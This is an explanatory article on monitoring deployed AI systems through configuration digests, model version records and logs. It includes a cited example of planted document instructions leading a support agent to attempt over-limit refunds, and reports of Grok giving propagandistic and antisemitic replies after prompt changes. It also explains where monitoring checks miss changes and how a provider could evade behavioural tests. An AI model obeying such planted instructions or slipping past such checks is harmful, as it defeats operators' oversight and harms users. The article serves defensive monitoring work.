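# Monitoring deployed AI systems for safety through configuration, version and logging records

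## What does telemetry from a deployed AI system record, and why does it matter for safety?

Telemetry is the data that a running system emits about its own state and activity. Operators of ordinary software have long used it to find out why a website is slow or why a payment failed. A deployed AI system, one that people or other programs already depend on, emits the same sort of data plus some that older software didn't need, such as which version of a model answered a request and under which instructions. These records matter for safety because people approve an AI system based on tests of one particular configuration, and telemetry lets the operator check whether that configuration is still in service.

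### The parts of a deployed system

A language model is stored as a large file of numbers, called weights, but users rarely interact with the weights alone. Srivastava (2026), in *R-BED*, a preprint on how to get from test results to a decision to deploy, calls what they use a "configured system", which includes the model and its prompts, tools, permissions, retrieval sources, memory, workflow, data, safeguards and operating context. Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues (2026), in *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing*, point out that data pipelines, services and APIs (the interfaces through which programs call one another) can also influence how the whole system behaves.

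The table gives the main parts, with an invented example of a change to each in an assistant that serves a shop's customers.

| Part | What it does | A change that could alter behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Turn the text so far into probabilities for the next fragment | The provider swaps in a newer model |
| System prompt | Gives standing instructions ahead of the customer's message | Someone deletes the line that forbids legal advice |
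| Sampling settings | Govern how much chance enters the choice of words | The "temperature" goes from 0.2 to 1.0 |
| Input and output filters | Block messages or replies that match a rule | A looser threshold lets more through |
| Retrieval data | Supplies documents that the system adds to the prompt | An old returns policy re-enters the index |
| Tools and permissions | Let the model act, within limits | The refund limit goes from £100 to £1,000 |
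| Routing | Sends each request to one of several models or servers | Overflow traffic goes to a cheaper model |
| Monitors | Check activity and raise alarms | Alerts go to an inbox that nobody reads |

Only the first row involves a new model. The monitors are on the list because the operator relies on them to learn about changes in the other rows, and they can be reconfigured too.

Experiments confirm that a model's surroundings can affect its safety, though less uniformly than the table might suggest. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) tested six models on four safety benchmarks, both through direct calls and inside three kinds of scaffold, the program around a model that composes its prompts and handles its answers. Across 60,112 scored evaluations, two of the scaffolds changed the pooled safety score by no more than two percentage points. The third, a "map-reduce" scaffold, which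 splits a task among several model calls and merges the results, lowered it by 7.3 points. Some individual models' scores changed more than these averages. On a benchmark for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, the map-reduce scaffold lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8.

Some of this is an artefact of measurement. On multiple-choice questions, the map-reduce scaffold left the answer options out of most of its model calls, so the models were in effect answering a different question. Scaffold choice also explained only 0.5% of the variation in outcomes, against 15.1% for the choice of benchmark. Not every change to the scaffold makes a model less safe, but the pooled figures didn't show which way a particular model would move, and Gringras concludes that each configuration needs its own test. The missing answer options illustrate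 the problem, because the scaffold changed what the models saw in a way an evaluator could easily have missed.

### One request and the records it leaves

OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that publishes common formats for telemetry, defines the basic record types in *Signals*. A trace is the path of a request through an application, a metric is a measurement captured at runtime, and a log is a recording of an event. A safety monitor also needs configuration events, which record changes to the running system's settings, such as a prompt, a filter, a tool permission or a routing rule.

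Suppose a customer writes to the shop's assistant at 14:02 that a £40 kettle arrived broken. A router passes the message to a model. A search step fetches the returns policy, and the model requests a £40 refund through a tool. A payment service checks the amount against the refund limit and pays, and an output filter lets the reply through. The trace records these steps under one identifier, with a start and end time for each. The payment service writes a log entry that reads "14:02:09, refund of £40 allowed". The refund also adds one to a metric, the number of refunds this hour.

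Now suppose that a member of staff had raised the refund limit from £100 to £1,000 at 13:30. The trace, the log entry and the metric for the kettle would look the same. Only a configuration event recorded at 13:30 would show the change, and that event isn't tied to any customer's request. Without it, the first visible sign might be a £600 refund days later.

Standard tracing of model calls has a similar gap. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* lists the fields that the record of one model call should carry (a "span" is one step in a trace). The recommended fields include the sampling settings, the number of input and output tokens (fragments of text), and the name of the model that responded. That name can be more specific than the one requested, as when a program requests "gpt-4" and gets a response from "gpt-4-0613". Such a name is a model version identifier,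 as is any date stamp or digest that identifies the model that served a request. The system instructions and tool definitions, however, are recorded only if the operator opts in. The convention advises against recording tool definitions by default because they can be large, and warns that the instructions may contain sensitive information. An operator who keeps the defaults will therefore have a model name for most calls but no copy of the instructions or tool definitions the model received. The convention still had "Development" status in an April 2026 copy, and OpenTelemetry has since moved these fields to a separate repository, so the details may change.

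### Baselines, digests and alarms

A record of a change is of little use without an approved baseline to compare it with. This baseline is the recorded set of components and settings that someone reviewed and authorised to run. An unapproved change is any difference between the running system and the baseline that nobody has approved, whether accidental or deliberate.

Files can be compared with the baseline almost exactly. A hash function computes a short string, called a digest, from a file's contents, and changing even one character produces a different digest. If the baseline holds the digest of the approved system prompt, a program can compute the digest of the running prompt every minute and compare the two. A mismatch shows that the text differs, but not how it differs or whether the difference matters.

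Someone without access to the file, such as a customer who sees only an API, has to infer a change from the system's behaviour, which also varies by chance. Suppose an assistant in its approved state refuses 10% of a certain kind of test request, and the customer sends 100 such requests a day and raises an alarm at 16 or more refusals. If the requests are independent, chance alone will trigger the alarm on about 4% of days, or roughly 15 times a year. This is the false-alarm rate, the share of cases without a real change in which a test signals one. If a change raises the true refusal rate to 20%, the alarm will sound on about 87% of days. This is the test's power, the share of real changes of a given size that it detects. For a smaller change, from 10% to 13%, the power is only about 22%. Lowering the alarm threshold would catch more small changes but also produce more false alarms. The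 usual way to improve both power and the false-alarm rate is to send more requests, which costs money.

### Why safety evidence depends on configuration

A safety evaluation supports the claim that risk is within some bound if a particular configuration runs under conditions like those of the test. When the configuration changes, that claim remains true of the tested configuration but no longer applies to the deployed system. The new system may be just as safe, or safer, but the operator no longer has evidence either way.

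Srivastava holds, as is common in work on AI assurance, that evidence supports a claim only for the configuration, conditions and period that produced it. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) lists model updates, retraining, data refreshes, scaffolding updates and new tools as changes that can each alter the risk and invalidate static evidence. Owotogbe and colleagues add changes in production data and deployment conditions, so evidence can become outdated even when no setting changes.

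*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) examines the safety case that Google DeepMind published for Gemini 2.5 Pro. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to deploy. The reviewers object that without configuration management (controlled, documented change), test results for one version do not transfer to later versions. They also could not tell whether the "AI model" in the argument meant the language model alone or included its scaffolds, long-term memory, tools and guardrails. This ambiguity makes it hard to say which later changes would void the case.

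The worked example in Srivastava, a support agent with invented test results, shows how much the safety evidence can depend on parts of the system other than the model. In early tests, 3 of 20 documents with planted instructions induced the agent to attempt a refund above its limit. The team then adds an authorisation check on the server and forces 60 over-limit attempts. None completes, which gives an upper 95% confidence bound of 6% on the true completion rate, below the 10% the team had set for a small pilot. But planted instructions can still lead the agent to make the tool call, so the protection depends entirely on the server-side check. If someone switched that check off, the model version identifier would stay the same, but the 6% bound would no longer hold. In the example, the authorisation to run the agent lapses automatically when the version of the model, the tools or the authorisation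 service changes, but this works only if the authoriser finds out about the change.

Taken strictly, the argument would require an operator to repeat every test after fixing a typo. Srivastava instead proposes that the operator record which parts of the system each piece of evidence depends on, and how critically. A major change to a critical part then invalidates the evidence, a minor change to a critical part calls for a re-test, and a patch to a peripheral part leaves the evidence valid. The proposal has not yet been validated empirically. Srivastava also concedes that the rules apply to each change separately, so many small patches could together make the system very different from the one tested without any single patch triggering a re-test.

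### Approved and unapproved changes

Most changes to a live system are presumably approved and harmless. Some approved changes still do harm. Barrett and colleagues count the CrowdStrike outage of 2024 and the Knight Capital trading losses of 2012 as accepted changes that ordinary controls failed to stop. Other changes are never approved. For example, an engineer might edit the prompt on the live server and forget to file the edit, or an intruder might turn off a filter. The engineer's edit might well be an improvement, but nobody has tested it.

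Telemetry is most directly useful for detecting unapproved changes, because a program can check whether a running setting matches the approved one. An approved but harmful change passes the same check, since approval made it part of the baseline. Noticing the problem then requires evidence about how the system behaves. Change records help mainly after someone has noticed it, by showing what changed shortly before the problem began and so what to reverse.

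### Recording, comparing and acting

Recording an unapproved change helps protect people only if a person or a program compares the record with the approved baseline, and someone with the authority to undo the change or stop the system does so in time.

Srivastava gives a formula for a similar chain, written for failures in general. The share of failures contained is *d* × *t* × *c*, where *d* is the probability that the operator detects a failure, *t* is the probability of intervening in time given detection, and *c* is the probability that a timely intervention contains the failure. With illustrative values of 0.95, 0.5 and 0.9, the share is about 43%. Raising detection from 0.95 to 0.99 would add less than two percentage points, while raising timely intervention from 0.5 to 0.75 would add about 21. If nobody ever intervenes in time, no failures are contained, however good the detection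 is. Equating containment with avoided harm requires further assumptions, including that a contained failure does no harm and that the monitoring does not itself change how often failures occur.

Practitioners report trouble with each of these steps. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), held three workshops in April and May 2025 and reviewed 87 papers. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, published in March 2026 as NIST AI 800-4, sort what they heard and read into six categories of monitoring:

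- functionality: does the system still work as intended?
- operational: does the infrastructure give consistent service?
- human factors: how do people and the system interact?
- security: where is the system open to attack and misuse?
- compliance: does the system keep to laws, standards and policies?
- large-scale impacts: what are the wide downstream effects?

None of the six monitoring categories is specifically about configuration change. It would fall mostly under operational and compliance monitoring, and those two took up a smaller share of the workshop comments and the literature than the others did.

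Rao and colleagues list fragmented logging across distributed infrastructure as a barrier to recording. The kettle refund shows why this is hard. The model may run on a vendor's machines, the search step on a second company's and the refund check inside the payment service, each with its own log, and a change to the refund limit would appear only in the payment service's log. Workshop attendees asked whether anyone had established performance baselines for comparison, and wanted thresholds for how large a deviation should trigger a review. One attendee found it unclear what the plan was once a monitor had flagged an anomaly, and another asked, "If anything is found, who can act on it?" The NIST staff worked from near-verbatim notes, which two reviewers sorted by theme. These notes are good evidence that practitioners meet these problems, but not of how many do.

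Rao and colleagues also list "underutilization of telemetry data" as a gap. This rests on one attendee's remark, reported under human factors, that the field should think more deeply about what telemetry reveals about usage patterns. It is not evidence that operators collect configuration records and leave them unread. O'Reilly's *The State of Modern Observability* separates user telemetry, such as button clicks and session length, from performance telemetry, and the remark is clearly about user telemetry. NIST's *New Report*, which announces the publication, includes fragmented logging among the barriers it highlights but does not mention the underuse of telemetry.

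## Which configuration and version records reveal an unapproved change?

The most direct way to find an unapproved change is to compare the running system with its approved baseline. This requires a hash of every component that can affect behaviour, regular reports from every running copy of the system, and a record of approvals. These are ordinary software practices, and most of the difficulties are in details such as which text to hash and how to treat a server that sends no report.

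### Comparing running copies with the baseline

The operator starts by listing the system's components. The weights, the system prompt and the filters are obvious, but others are easy to forget. An assistant that searches before it answers may have a separate prompt for the search step, and the code that assembles the final prompt can add its own text. The list should also include the credentials that let someone alter the live system and the people who receive alerts. *Recursive Governance* (Nila Narayanan and Nagaraj, 2026), a proposal for tracking AI agents in financial institutions, describes a program that would build much of this list by scanning each agent's configuration file for the model, the tools, the digest of the system prompt and the other systems the agent depends on. The scan would run on a fixed schedule and whenever someone saved a change to those files.

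Next, a program computes a digest for each component. For a file, this takes one command. A setting such as a temperature of 0.2 may have no file of its own, so the program writes all the settings out as text, always in the same order and format, and hashes that text. Otherwise, identical settings on two servers could produce different digests. Some systems insert today's date into the prompt, so a digest of the finished text would change every midnight. Hashing the template before the date is inserted avoids this. Where retrieval data changes hourly by design, a digest of the list of permitted sources is probably more useful than a digest of the documents.

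The baseline stores the approved digests with the full text they were computed from, the approver's name, the date and the test results that supported the approval. An investigator needs the full text to see which lines differ. Morgan (2026) proposes a similar store, a numbered bundle that ties together the model version, dataset identifiers, settings and governance policies, but the proposal is conceptual and Morgan did not test it on a deployed system. People who can edit the live system should not be able to edit the baseline, because they could change both and leave no difference to find.

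Every running copy then computes the same digests from what it has loaded and sends them to a central program, along with its name and the time. To save traffic, a copy can hash all its component digests together and send only the resulting string. The central program then needs the component digests only if that string differs from the expected one, to identify which part changed.

The last step is to look for an approval that covers each difference, since otherwise every planned release would set off an alarm. A useful approval names the new digest, the copies it applies to and how long it is valid. A program can't check a change against an approval that reads only "improve the refund wording", and a careless reviewer might take it to cover whatever text the engineer installed. If a valid approval exists, the baseline is out of date and needs updating; otherwise, the change is unapproved.

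### Why the deployment record isn't enough

A deployment tool, the program that installs new versions on servers, records what it was instructed to install, which is usually but not always what runs. A server can miss an update because it was restarting at the time. A process can keep the old prompt in memory after the file on disk has changed. An engineer can edit the live file by hand, or another program can add text to the prompt on its way to the model. In each case the tool's record still matches the baseline, because both describe the intended configuration rather than the running one.

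xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, provides a public example of a record that differed from the running system. In May 2025 it promised to publish the system prompts of its chatbot Grok on GitHub, a site for sharing code. Two months later it attributed a series of offensive replies partly to a line about not being afraid to offend people who are "politically correct". The software developer Simon Willison pointed out that this line was absent from the history of the published prompts, and that xAI updated the repository by hand. Anyone who had compared the repository with an approved prompt would have found nothing wrong while the model was receiving the extra line.

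If a copy computes its digest from the instructions just before they go to the model, the digest covers both hand edits to the prompt file and text that arrives later. A digest of the file on disk covers only the hand edits. In either case the copy is reporting on itself, so an intruder who controls it could make it send the approved digest. Signed records and hardware attestation address part of that problem.

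### An example with 40 copies

Suppose the shop's assistant runs as 40 copies behind a load balancer, a program that distributes incoming requests among them. Each copy reports its digests once a minute. The shop updated the model that afternoon, and at 15:00 the central program finds that 37 copies match the baseline. Copy 12 has a different prompt digest, copy 27 has a different weight digest, and copy 33 last reported at 14:41.

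No approval covers the prompt on copy 12. The digest can't show whether the cause was a forgotten experiment or an intruder. The operator should stop sending requests to copy 12, save its prompt before restarting anything, compare the text with the approved version and check who logged in. If the load balancer shares requests evenly, copy 12 handles 2.5% of them. If its prompt raises the refusal rate there from 10% to 20%, the rate across all 40 copies rises only to 10.25%. The daily test of 100 requests described earlier would almost never detect that increase. The digest comparison detects the changed prompt within about a minute, however small its effect.

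The weight digest on copy 27 matches last month's baseline, so the likely cause is a failed update. Someone once approved that model, but the approval has lapsed, and the old weights are now running with a new prompt and new filters, a combination that perhaps nobody has tested. The shop may also have had a reason to replace the old model. Old and new models normally run side by side for a while during a planned update, so the approval should permit both until a stated time. If that time was 14:30, copy 27 was allowed to run the old weights at 14:15, but still running them at 15:00 is a fault.

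Copy 33 is harder to interpret. The operator may have switched it off because traffic fell, or it may have crashed. It may also still be answering customers but not reporting, either because it lost its connection to the central program or because someone disabled its reporting. If the load balancer's records show that copy 33 received a request at 14:59, customers are getting answers from a copy in an unknown configuration, and the operator should treat it like copy 12 until it reports again.

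Copies that stop reporting need their own category because ordinary dashboards tend to hide them. A dashboard that counts only mismatches would show two problems and imply that the other 38 copies are healthy. One that displays the last value received would show copy 33 as matching, based on a report 19 minutes old. The accurate result is 37 matching, two different and one unknown. If the program counted silence as a match, the easiest way to hide a change would be to switch off the reports. Single lost messages are common, so the program might wait for three missed reports before raising an alarm.

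Somebody could also have started a 41st copy for a test and never added it to the list. That copy would not appear as a mismatch or a missing report, but the load balancer's list of destinations may show it if it receives traffic through the load balancer.

### What each record catches

The table compares ten records that an operator could include in such a check. The false alarms it lists are inferred from how each record works rather than measured.

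| Record | What it catches | What it misses | Likely false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight digest | Any change to the model file, including a compressed substitute | Changes to prompts, tools or serving software; changes made in memory after loading | Someone saves the same weights in a new file format |
| Model version identifier | A move to a model with a different name | New weights behind an old name | The provider starts to return a longer form of the same name |
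| Prompt digest | Any edit, down to one character | Text that enters after the program computes the digest | Inserted dates, stray spaces |
| Sampling settings | A changed temperature or length limit | A server that overrides the requested value | Tasks that rightly use different settings |
| Filter status | A filter that is off or has a new threshold | A filter that is on but that some requests bypass | Short restarts |
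| Tool permissions | A new tool or a higher refund limit | New behaviour inside a tool whose permissions stay the same | Temporary access that someone granted properly but recorded late |
| Routing rules | Traffic going to an unapproved model | Rerouting inside a provider's own service | Planned switches during an outage |
| Access to production credentials | Someone using the power to change the live system outside the normal release process | Harmful edits by someone who goes through that process | Emergency repairs, routine replacement of keys |
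| Monitor status | A monitor that has stopped or been disabled | A monitor that runs but reads the wrong data | Maintenance |
| Alert recipients | Alerts redirected to an abandoned inbox | A correct recipient who ignores them | Staff changes, new duty rotas |

The entry for access to production credentials records actions, while most of the other entries describe a state. A state check will find a change however it was made, but only if the change is still in place when the check runs. If someone turns a filter off at 14:01 and on again at 14:08, checks at 14:00 and 14:10 would both find it working. An event record from the filter, or a log of who used the credentials, would show the gap. Action records also show who made the change and when, which a digest cannot. They may miss a change made by an unexpected route, so an operator needs both action records and state checks.

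False alarms add up quickly at this scale. Forty copies that each report ten records once a minute produce 576,000 comparisons a day. If only one in 100,000 failed for a trivial reason, the operator would get about six false alarms a day. Putting each record in a standard format before hashing it removes some of these. For settings that rarely change, the program could also require two mismatches in a row before raising an alarm. That would be a poor choice for tool permissions, where one minute at the wrong refund limit can cost money.

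The records also depend on one another. If someone disables a monitor and redirects its alerts, even an accurate prompt digest may reach nobody. The program that checks monitor status and alert recipients should therefore run separately from the monitors and send its alarms through another channel.

### When the model's name stays the same

Operators who run a model on their own machines can hash its weights, but those who rent one through an API usually can't and have to rely on the name the provider returns. OpenTelemetry's convention has separate fields for the requested and responding model names, `gen_ai.request.model` and `gen_ai.response.model`. When a vendor supplies the model, each field must contain the exact name. The convention requires the requested name whenever it is available but only recommends recording the responding name. An operator can therefore follow the convention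 and record only the requested name, which is less informative.

The gap matters because some names are aliases, labels that the provider can point at a different model. Suppose the shop's baseline lists the model as "assistant-latest", and on Tuesday the provider switches that label from version 3 to version 4. The shop's program still requests "assistant-latest" and its log still records that name, which matches the baseline. Nobody at the shop changed a setting, so there is no configuration event either. If the log also held the responding model's name, and the provider filled it in with the specific version, that entry would change from version 3 to version 4 and the comparison would reveal the change.

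Google Cloud's *Model versions* describes auto-updated aliases of this kind, which move to each new stable Gemini model as soon as it is available. A 2025 edition of Anthropic's *Models overview* described aliases that typically moved within a week of a new release. It recommended using specific versions in production. A provider may well announce the move on its website, but that doesn't create an event in the customer's log.

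The form of a model name doesn't reliably show whether the provider can point it to a different version. Anthropic states that from the 4.6 generation on, names without a date, such as `claude-sonnet-4-6`, refer to fixed versions. For earlier models, the short name was an alias and the dated name was fixed. Google Cloud's table of aliases listed `gemini-2.0-flash-001` as the stable version behind `gemini-2.0-flash`, but gave `gemini-2.5-pro` as both the alias and the stable version. A log entry that reads `gemini-2.5-pro` therefore doesn't show whether the program requested the alias or the stable version.

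Even a model name that includes a version number may soon point to a different version. Google made `gemini-omni-1.1-flash`, a video model, generally available on August 27, 2026. According to Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, which collects vendors' notices, requests for that name will go to version 1.2 from December 3, about 14 weeks later. A customer whose baseline lists 1.1 would need to log which model responded, or read the notice, to know that the approved version had been replaced.

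The name of the model that responded seems to be available only on some services. A developer reported in *Gemini-flash-latest on Vertex AI*, a post on Google's developer forum, that they couldn't find a way to tell which model the alias stood for on Vertex AI, Google's cloud platform. A reply in another thread, *Inconsistent Model Name*, includes a short program for Google's Gemini API that prints the specific version from the response. These are individual users' reports, and the services may have changed since. An operator can check a particular service by sending one request and seeing whether the response names the model.

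OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for OpenAI client operations* adds a field called `openai.response.system_fingerprint`, a short code meant to track changes in the environment that serves the model. If the code changes but the model name doesn't, that would be a reason to rerun some tests, but operators can't tell from the code what changed or whether it affects answers. OpenTelemetry also warns that the recorded provider may not be the actual one, because some services accept requests in OpenAI's format and pass them to models from other companies.

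OpenTelemetry's conventions for generative AI include fields for the prompt's name and the agent's version, but not for a digest of the instructions. If someone edits a prompt without renaming it, the name field stays the same. An operator who wants a prompt digest in every trace has to define a field for it.

Customers who rent a model should request a fixed version, record the requested and returned model names on every call, and raise an alarm when the returned name isn't in the baseline. This relies on the provider reporting names accurately. Customers who doubt the returned name can send the model test questions and look for changes in its answers.

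### Checking the prompt at every call

Operators control their prompts even when they don't control the model, so they can compare full digests of the prompts. Nila Narayanan and Nagaraj recommend a Prompt Registry that stores every version of an agent's system prompt with a digest. Each time the agent runs, a program hashes the prompt in use and compares the result with the registered digest. A mismatch raises an immediate alert and suspends the agent until someone has reviewed the change. A deliberate edit to the prompt counts as a change to the model, so the agent must pass its tests again before it can run.

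The default settings are less strict. Only agents in the highest-risk tier are checked at every call, while the middle tier is checked once a day and the lowest tier once a week. If a change happens at a random moment and stays in place, a daily check finds it after 12 hours on average, and a weekly check after three and a half days. Checking less often seems to save little computing time, since hashing a few pages of text takes well under a millisecond, far less than the model needs to write a reply. The stronger reason to check less often is the automatic suspension, because more checks give a badly formatted prompt more chances to stop the service.

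Nila Narayanan and Nagaraj proposed the registry but did not test it. Their simulation used 17 invented agents, with synthetic data in place of a language model's output. It tested how a failure in one agent blocks those that depend on it, and whether a monitor can detect an artificial shift in the agents' reasoning. It did not measure how often the registry would raise false alarms or miss a changed prompt. In the simulation, one failed agent blocked six others. If a prompt mismatch had the same effect, a stray space in one prompt could stop seven agents. An operator might prefer to save a copy of the unapproved prompt, reload the approved one and keep the agents running.

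The proposal treats new model versions similarly. For the highest tier, a program checks the provider's current version every hour, and a change suspends the agent until it passes new tests. This would work only where the provider reports the current version, and the developer on the Vertex AI forum said that it was not reported for `gemini-flash-latest`.

### Three changes to Grok

Grok answers questions in its own app and replies to posts on the social network X. In 2025, xAI or its staff attributed three episodes of strange or offensive behaviour to changes in Grok's instructions. Press reports quote these explanations but include no internal logs to check them against. The cases are still useful for asking which record would have shown each change, and when.

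By February 23, 2025, X users had found an instruction in Grok's prompt to ignore all sources that mention Musk or Donald Trump spreading misinformation. Latin Times (2025) reproduces the posts, one of which places the line in the part of the prompt that returns search results. Igor Babuschkin, xAI's cofounder and head of engineering, replied that an employee had made the change without asking anyone at the company for confirmation. He blamed a former OpenAI employee, according to Nolan's *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* (2025). xAI reversed the edit once users reported it, according to The Decoder's *xAI alters Grok chatbot to shield Elon Musk from misinformation claims* (2025). These accounts don't say when the edit was made, so it is unknown how long it went unnoticed.

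A digest of the search prompt would have differed from the baseline at the first check after the edit, and no approval would have matched it. A registry that covered only the main system prompt could have missed the edit. A deployment tool that refuses any prompt without an approval would have been an earlier safeguard, since a single employee was apparently able to deploy this one. Instead, users found the edit, which they could do because xAI doesn't hide its system prompts, a policy that Babuschkin defended in the same exchange. Users are likely to report a line that offends them, but a less provocative unapproved edit might have stayed in place for much longer.

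In May 2025, Grok began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions, including one about a baseball player's salary. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* quotes xAI's statement that at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on May 14, someone changed the prompt of the bot that replies on X to make it give a specific response on a political topic, bypassing the company's review process. The behaviour lasted several hours, according to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*.

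In this case, checking the prompt digest at every call would have detected the edit on the first reply after it, and checking once a minute would have detected it by about 3:16. Bypassing the review would not have prevented detection, because the review system would have had no approval for the new digest. A log of access to production credentials might have given a slightly earlier warning and would probably have identified the editor. Either alarm would have come in the middle of the night, so it would have helped only if someone was on duty or the system suspended the bot automatically.

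xAI announced three remedies, which IT-Online quotes more fully. It would publish its prompts so that the public could review "every prompt change that we make to Grok". It would add checks to stop employees from editing the prompt without review, and it would set up a team to respond around the clock to bad answers that automated systems miss. The new checks may have included a comparison of the running prompt with the approved one, but xAI didn't describe them.

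When later asked how many Jews Hitler killed, Grok expressed doubt about the accepted estimate of six million. *xAI blames unnamed, unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing white genocide into conversations*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that xAI attributed this answer to the same unauthorised change. If each trace had carried a prompt digest, xAI could have shown whether Grok was using the altered prompt when it gave that answer.

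**July 2025.** The third case began at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7, when an update to code "upstream" of the bot took effect, according to an xAI statement quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). The update restored outdated instructions, including the line about offending people and another to reflect the tone of the post in the reply. Grok went on to praise Hitler and repeat antisemitic claims. Staff noticed the replies on the morning of July 8. The update was live for 16 hours before xAI disabled the bot, so it ended at about 3 p.m. Even then, KEYT reports, users could still talk to Grok in a private tab.

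Several records in the table would probably not have revealed the change. xAI's explanation concerns instructions and code, so a weight digest and a version identifier would presumably have matched the approved values. A digest of the main prompt file would also have matched if the outdated lines were stored elsewhere. A digest of the upstream code would have changed, but xAI calls the change an update and doesn't say it was unauthorised. If someone had approved the code, comparing its digest with the approved one would have raised no alarm.

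A hash of the complete instructions, as the model received them, is the record most likely to have revealed the fault. Those instructions had changed, and if nobody had reviewed the new combination, the approval of the code didn't cover it. Checking the hash at every call would have exposed the change at the first reply that used the old lines, shortly after 11 p.m. and hours before staff saw the problem. The program has to hash the fixed instructions separately from the users' posts, because the posts differ every time.

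A stored copy of the approved instructions would also have shortened the search for the cause. NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) reports that xAI removed a directive from Grok's prompt on July 8, days before it published the explanation about upstream code. xAI says it ran multiple ablations to find the harmful lines. These tests remove one part at a time to see whether the behaviour stops. Comparing the running instructions with the approved ones would have shown the added lines at once, though xAI might still have needed ablations to determine which of those lines did the harm. xAI removed the outdated code, restructured the system and published the new system prompt.

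A digest's usefulness would have depended on how often the program checked it. A daily check at a random hour would have had a two-in-three chance of running during the 16 hours, and a weekly check only about a one-in-ten chance.

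## Can a customer tell that the model behind an API has changed?

A customer who doubts the model name an API returns can detect many changes by sending test prompts and checking whether the distribution of answers has shifted. The cheapest published tests would cost at most a few dollars a year per model, and some can detect very small changes. But none of them shows what changed, and a provider can evade most of them by sending only a few requests to a similar model.

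A provider may keep the same model name but substitute a cheaper model, add a hidden system prompt or change the default sampling settings. It may also quantise the weights, which means storing each number with fewer bits (8 instead of 16, say). This saves memory but slightly shifts the model's probabilities. Any of these changes may affect only a minority of requests.

Such a mixture can arise by accident. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, a bug introduced on August 5, 2025 misrouted about 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers configured for a longer context window. A load-balancing change on August 29 raised the share, which peaked at 16% during one hour on August 31, according to InfoQ (2025). Many users had problems while others saw normal performance, so their reports conflicted. Suppose the shop from the earlier examples had sent 100 test requests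 while the share was still 0.8%. If the misrouting was random, there was a 45% chance that none of those requests would have reached a wrong server.

### Why comparing single answers fails

At ordinary settings, a customer cannot tell whether the model has changed by asking the same question a week later and comparing the answers, because the model draws each token at random from its probabilities. Setting the temperature to zero should help, because the model then always picks the most probable token, but in practice the answers still vary.

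Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, attributes differences between a model's answers to the same prompt at temperature zero mainly to the other requests the server is handling at the same time. Computers round numbers, so the order of an addition can affect the result. Adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, because the rounding discards the 0.1. Subtracting 10²⁰ from itself and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. A server processes requests in batches, and the batch size affects the order in which its chips add numbers. The same prompt can therefore produce slightly different token probabilities when the server is busy than when it is quiet. When two tokens are almost equally probable, this can change which one the model picks, which in turn affects the rest of the answer.

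To measure the effect, the lab asked an open-weight model, Qwen3-235B, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. The answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". By the end, there were 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. Someone who compared one saved answer with one new one would therefore see a difference more than 92% of the time, even though the model was the same.

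After the lab installed arithmetic routines that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical. Providers could do the same, but this would slow their service. In a separate test on a smaller model, the time to serve 1,000 requests rose from 26 seconds to 42. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports a smaller average slowdown of about 34%.

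Differences between providers' hardware and software add to the problem. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) ran their own copies of two small open models and sent the same 100 prompts to commercial services offering them. At temperature zero, the services' outputs never exactly matched the local ones.

### Comparing many answers with a reference

The same prompt can produce different answers, so a test has to compare a reference set of answers with a new set. A reference set collected earlier from the same API reveals changes since then, but not a substitution that was already in place. A reference set from a trusted copy of the model reveals both, but this is possible only for models whose weights are public.

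The customer then reduces the difference between the two sets to one number and needs to know how large that number gets by chance. A common way to find out is a permutation test, in which a program pools the two sets, splits them again at random and recalculates the number, perhaps 1,000 times. If the original number is larger than 95% of the recalculated ones, the customer treats the difference as a sign of a change, with a false-alarm rate of about 5%. That may be acceptable for a single audit, but an hourly check at the same threshold would produce about 438 false alarms a year.

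Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, applied this approach to language models. Their preferred statistic is built on the number of positions at which two answers to the same prompt have the same token, and it combines three averages:

difference = (agreement within the reference set) + (agreement within the new set) − 2 × (agreement between the sets)

Suppose two answers from the same set agree at 12 of 50 positions on average, while two answers from different sets agree at only 10. Adding the averages for the two sets and subtracting twice the cross-set average gives 12 + 12 − 20 = 4, before any scaling. If one model had written both sets, all three averages would be about equal and the result would be close to zero. This quantity is a form of maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a standard measure of the distance between two distributions.

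In simulations with 25 prompts and an average of 10 answers to each, the test had a median power of 77.4% against quantised and watermarked models, at a false-alarm rate of 5%. (Watermarking skews a model's choice of words so that someone can later recognise its text.) The test was much worse at distinguishing 16-bit weights from 32-bit ones. It detected light fine-tuning (a little further training) more than half the time, even when the training data was code and the test prompts came from Wikipedia.

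Gao and colleagues then audited 31 endpoints, each a particular model at a particular provider, in the summer of 2024. All were offered as versions of Meta's Llama, so Meta's published weights could serve as the reference. An endpoint failed only if its answers differed from those of both the 32-bit and the 16-bit weights. Eleven failed. Each audit cost less than a dollar. On one task, the answers from Perplexity's Llama-3 8B were about as far from the reference as those of GPT-3.5 Turbo, a different model. The paper discloses that Liang, a co-author, co-founded Together AI, whose endpoints all passed, and states that no audited provider saw the results before publication.

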